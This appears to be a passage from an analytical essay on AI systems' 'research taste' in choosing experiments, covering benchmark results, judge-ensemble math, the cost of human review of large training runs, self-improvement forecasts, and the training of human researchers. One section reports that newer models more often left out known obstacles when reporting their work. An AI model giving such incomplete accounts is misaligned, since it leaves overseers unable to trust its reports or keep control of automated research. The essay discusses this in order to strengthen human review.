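The most direct evidence comes from TasteVal, where the best models' compute efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Newer models also make better use of a long budget. GPT-5 improved its solution after the first 30 of 40 GPU-hours in only 21% of its runs, compared with 43% for Fable 5.1. Older models such as o1 mostly kept tuning the hyperparameters of their first working solution. Jaffe and Sherburn think companies may not yet be training models directly for experimental taste. If so, the gains so far are a by-product of general improvement, and deliberate training could speed them up.

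AI systems can also learn from more experiments than any person sees. A researcher who finished one experiment every working day for ten years would have seen about 2,500 results. Wang, Liu and colleagues collected 2,653 in their archive, and Claude Opus 5 could read several hundred of them before making a forecast. This comparison slightly overstates the model's advantage, because a researcher who watches a run also notices things the archive doesn't record, such as a wobble at an odd place in the loss curve. Archives also contain few very large runs, since laboratories do few of them.

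Thinking before a run is cheap for an AI system, so a laboratory could ask for a hundred opinions on every large experiment. The benefit depends on how independent the opinions are. In Patat's model of telescope referees, the errors of a single referee have a standard deviation α of 1.7 times that of true quality. If a share *c* of the error variance is common to all *n* judges, choosing by their average captures this share of the gain from a perfect ranking:

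$$r = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + \alpha^2\left(c + \frac{1-c}{n}\right)}}$$

One judge captures 51% and a hundred independent judges capture 99%. If the judges share half of their error variance, a hundred of them capture only 64%, less than the 71% that three independent judges capture. Copies of one model probably share a large part of their errors, because they learned from the same text. A laboratory would gain more by asking several different models and a few people than by asking one model many times.

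Researchers may also be worse at choosing experiments than they assume. Karpathy spent months tuning the training setup of a small language model by hand, and an agent then found improvements in one night, including some that depended on each other. According to The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says humans are now the bottleneck in AI research*, he argues that researchers at the big laboratories trust their intuition too much. But he limits his advice to work with an objective metric, and expects AI to do worse on anything "softer". When Wen, Si and colleagues asked 25 researchers to compare pairs of published ideas, the researchers did no better than chance, although they spent only minutes on each pair.

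### Why people might keep it longer

Picking the problem is the part of research taste with the least evidence. Jaffe and Sherburn leave it out of TasteVal and warn that it may improve more slowly than what they measure. Other researchers have tested research judgment by having models rank finished papers, but a model's training data may already show which papers succeeded. Some have checked whether generated ideas resemble later high-impact papers, though impact depends partly on fashion. Others have compared models' opinions with experts' preferences, but a model that matched expert opinion perfectly would also repeat the experts' mistakes.

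The available tests suggest a gap between how well AI systems choose questions and how well they design studies. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) compared AI systems' proposals with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to pick better questions. That comparison covers only one scholar in one field, and Kirgis and colleagues saw nearly the reverse in machine learning, where agents had reasonable ideas but tested them badly.

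*LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) offers a similar case in biology, with 20 tasks built from the records of real laboratories in drug discovery and genomics. Each task stops at the point where the scientists had to decide what to do next. An agent reads the records that existed then, commits to a next step, and earns points for meeting 20 to 22 criteria based on the laboratory's decision. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 met about 41% of the criteria, and three other models met between 18% and 30%. The agents interpreted earlier results well but rarely chose the right next experiment.

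That score probably understates their ability, because a different but equally good experiment would lose points and the developers had reworked any task that an AI system solved too easily. More importantly, a one-sentence hint was often enough to show that the agents had the necessary knowledge. Missing knowledge takes time to acquire, but better prompts or training may fix a failure to use existing knowledge. So the result is stronger evidence that people choose better today than that they still will in two years.

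Picking problems is difficult partly because it depends on priorities as well as skill. If one change makes a model cheaper to run and another makes it better at mathematics, the choice depends on what the company wants. Even a forecaster who predicted both effects perfectly would need someone to decide which matters more.

#### Slow feedback on large runs

Learning to make good bets takes many bets with known outcomes, and very large runs supply few. Suppose one chooser is right about a proposed run 70% of the time and another 60% of the time. To tell them apart by two standard errors, a laboratory needs about

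$$n = \frac{4\,[\,0.7 \times 0.3 + 0.6 \times 0.4\,]}{0.1^2} = 180$$

decisions from each, if their errors are independent. With small experiments, agents can produce 180 outcomes in days. A laboratory that trains four very large models a year would need 45 years, and its record would still lack the runs it turned down.

No executive has seen 180 such runs either, so slow feedback is a reason to doubt everyone's judgment of large runs. It gives people an advantage only if their experience from smaller work carries over better than an AI system's does. People and AI systems can both get feedback sooner by making intermediate forecasts that a laboratory can check earlier. For example, they can predict the loss of each model in a series of increasing sizes, and consistently correct predictions would be some evidence of good judgment about the final run.

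#### Whether taste comes only from watching experiments

Another argument is that researchers acquire taste by running experiments and being surprised, and can't get it by reasoning alone. If so, scarce compute limits how much an AI system's taste can improve as well as how many ideas it can test, and a thousand agents thinking about the same hundred results would learn little more than one agent.

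The premise is plausible for new kinds of model, where no one has seen any results. But a laboratory can show every result to every copy of a model, while a human team's experience is spread across people who forget and leave. The recent gains on TasteVal are also hard to reconcile with the strict version of this argument, because the models seem to have improved without special training in choosing experiments. They could have learned from published papers, code and the results of other people's runs. If so, their taste should be best on well-studied topics and weakest on ideas that nobody has tried.

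#### Whether the gains run out

Most of the models' submissions on TasteVal adjusted or combined published methods, and none was an invention. Jaffe and Sherburn cite Tom Cunningham and Manish Shetty of METR, who argue that progress on many benchmarks of AI research has come from the same kind of shallow optimization. Tuning and recombination yield a lot at first, but each further gain may require a deeper change. If research keeps accelerating only when AI systems produce new ideas, rapid improvement at tuning is weak evidence of how long the acceleration will last.

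The human experts' submissions contained no inventions either. AI submissions that substantially changed a published method were rare before GPT-5.6 Sol, at most one in 30 for any model, but became more common afterwards. One of OpenAI's pretraining researchers credited an agent with key insights. But a laboratory's biggest advances may come from a few unusual ideas, and nobody has yet measured how often AI systems choose to pursue one.

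### Designing a run, dividing a budget and approving a very large run

The arguments apply with different force to different decisions, so the choice of experiments will probably pass to AI systems in stages.

| Decision | Typical size | Time until the result is known | Evidence on AI systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designing one run | Up to thousands of GPU-hours | Hours or days | As good as strong experts on one processor with a fixed score |
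| Dividing a project's budget among ideas | Thousands to millions | Weeks | Poor when agents manage it themselves, better with a fixed rule |
| Approving a very large run | Millions | Months | Almost none |

Agents already design many small runs, partly because checking them costs too much. Jaffe and Sherburn valued their experts' time at $119 an hour. At $2 per GPU-hour, a one-day run on one GPU costs $48, as much as 24 minutes of such an expert's time. Reviewing the plan for longer than that costs more than the run. The expert would do better to set rules for a class of runs, such as a cap on GPU-hours and a minimum number of seeds, and look only at the surprising results.

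Dividing a budget is harder for agents, because they have to know when to abandon an idea and when to return to it. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an AI as Normal Technology article by members of Kirgis and colleagues' team, reports that both agents in their study dropped their most ambitious aims within a day. A laboratory can automate part of this decision without trusting an agent's judgment, because successive halving divides compute among versions of one idea by formula. People will probably keep control for longer over how compute is divided between projects with different aims, such as cheaper serving and better reasoning, because that depends on the company's priorities.

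For very large runs, human review costs little compared with the compute. A run of 10 million GPU-hours costs about $20 million, and a week of review by ten people would cost about $48,000, or 0.24% of that. The review is worth paying for even if the AI system's recommendation is usually better and people improve the decision only slightly. The cost of reviewers therefore gives companies little reason to remove people from these decisions, although competition to move fast might give them one.

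Approving a large run is also a decision about safety. OpenAI states that whether to proceed with increasingly automated research must depend on people's ability to keep control of it. Reviewers need accurate information to keep that control, and more of it now comes from agents. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that in November OpenAI judged GPT-6.2 Astra to be its first released model at the "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. The company also found that the new models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. A committee that reads only an agent's summary of the pilot experiments could approve a run because the summary left out a problem. It would be safer to have someone other than the proposing agent check the raw results first.

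### How forecasts of AI progress use taste

Some forecasters think research taste could make AI progress accelerate very rapidly. The AI Futures Model, which Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues at the AI Futures Project published in December 2025, simulates how long it will take to reach artificial superintelligence, meaning AI systems that far surpass people. Once AI systems in the model can do all the coding, the speed of progress depends heavily on how quickly taste improves with effective compute (physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms).

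The AI Futures Project describes a possible "taste-only singularity", in which better taste alone makes each doubling of AI's contribution to research come faster than the last. As a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose each doubling of algorithmic efficiency needs 50% more research than the one before, because ideas get harder to find. If each doubling also improves taste enough to make research 60% more productive, the next doubling takes 1.5/1.6, or 94%, as long. After ten doublings, the next takes about half as long as the first did. If taste raises productivity by only 40%, each doubling takes 7% longer than the one before, and after ten the next takes twice as long as the first. A small difference in how fast taste improves can therefore determine whether progress speeds up or slows down.

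Until recently, forecasters set this rate by judgment. Jaffe and Sherburn replaced Kokotajlo's figure with their own and ran the model 10,000 times. They measured general capability in points on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index.

| | Kokotajlo's August 2026 parameters | With TasteVal's rate |
|---|---|---|
| Index points per doubling of taste | About 8 | 4.6 |
| Simulations with a taste-only singularity | 51% | 88% |
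| Chance of superintelligence before 2030 | 46% | 69% |
| Median arrival of superintelligence | 2030.5 | 2028.9 |

Jaffe and Sherburn call these naive extrapolations, not forecasts. They assume that the recent trend continues, that taste improves at the same rate in a large laboratory as on eight tasks with one processor each, and that unmeasured skills such as picking problems improve just as fast. If those skills lag, the results are upper bounds. Large laboratories run many experiments in parallel, and taste might improve faster there than TasteVal's serial runs suggest.

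The data favor faster improvement than forecasters had assumed, but they don't rule out the assumed rate. The 95% interval for TasteVal's rate runs from 3.1 to 8.8 index points per doubling, which includes Kokotajlo's original figure of about 8. The new rate also comes from models released since December 2025, a period of less than a year.

Jaffe and Sherburn made a similar substitution in Cunningham and colleagues' model of recursive self-improvement, which originally had no separate place for taste. There, progress sustains itself if each index point raises research effort by more than about 15%. Their result corresponds to the condition

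$$s_A\,\gamma + s_E\,\frac{\ln 2}{d} > 0.154$$

where *s*<sub>A</sub> is the share of research spending on agents, *s*<sub>E</sub> the share on experiments that AI directs, γ the factor for agents, which Cunningham and colleagues put between 0.15 and 0.3, and *d* the number of index points per doubling of taste. The table gives the smallest γ that meets the condition. Its middle column uses the slow end of TasteVal's interval.

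| Spending on agents, experiments and people | Without taste | Taste doubles every 8.8 points | Taste doubles every 4.6 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60%, 40%, none | 0.26 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| 40%, 60%, none | 0.39 | 0.27 | 0.16 |
| 47%, 20%, 33% | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| 27%, 40%, 33% | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.35 |

In a fully automated laboratory, adding experimental taste makes self-sustaining progress possible over most of the plausible range of γ. If people still account for a third of spending, self-sustaining progress requires a γ near the top of that range, and it becomes impossible once experiments account for more than about 30% of spending. The calculation also assumes that Cunningham and colleagues' factor for agents doesn't already include experimental taste. If it does, the calculation counts taste twice.

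Who chooses the experiments affects the forecast because only experiments that AI directs enter the taste term. For the first row with the faster rate of improvement, the required γ rises from 0.16 to 0.21 if people direct half of the spending on experiments. A company that kept people in charge of its large runs would weaken the feedback loop, but it would also get less from its compute if the AI systems chose better.

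### How people can learn the skill when agents run the small experiments

Researchers have traditionally learned to choose experiments by running many small ones, and agents now do much of that work. Undark's *What the Rise of AI Scientists May Mean for Human Research* (2026) reports that critics worry AI scientists could displace the next generation of researchers. Companies that want people to approve large runs in ten years have to find another way to train them.

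The easiest substitute is for the trainee to forecast each run before an agent launches it. She writes down the score she expects, how likely the change is to help, and which result would make her stop the run early. Opus 5.0 often did the same on TasteVal when it had to think for longer between experiments. A trainee who made five forecasts each working day would have 180 results in about seven weeks, enough to show whether she is right 60% or 70% of the time. She would also learn which kinds of change she misjudges.

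She should record her own forecast before reading the agent's recommendation. Otherwise she may adopt its view, as the participants in the causal-inference trial did, and her track record will reflect the agent's judgment instead of her own. Comparing the two forecasts after the run also shows her manager where she does better and where the agent does.

Old projects can serve as practice cases, as they do in LabBench. The trainee sees the records up to a decision, chooses the next experiment, and then finds out what the team did and what happened. Replays are quick and need no GPUs, but they can show only the results of experiments that somebody ran. If the trainee proposes a different experiment, an agent can sometimes run it.

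Practice with real compute need not be expensive either. A TasteVal attempt uses 40 GPU-hours, which cost $100 at the $2.50 an hour that Jaffe and Sherburn assumed, so the trainee's time is the scarce input. A supervisor can teach her to allow for seed noise, as the strongest experts did, by giving her ten apparent improvements, several of them only noise, and asking her which to rerun.

A researcher who never touches the code may lose some useful experience. When she cleans her own data, she sees the duplicates and the mislabeled pages, and often gets her next idea from them. She could keep doing a few projects by hand, perhaps one in ten, and read the raw outputs of some of the agents' runs. No one has established how much of this practice a researcher needs. A laboratory could find out by randomly assigning new researchers to different mixes of hand-run and agent-run experiments and comparing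 their forecasts of experimental results a year later.

Very large runs are too rare for trainees to practice choosing them, so trainees have to learn from other people's decisions. A company could let junior researchers attend the meetings where it approves such runs and record their forecasts and reasons beforehand. When a run finishes, the company could compare the results with those notes and with the senior staff's forecasts.
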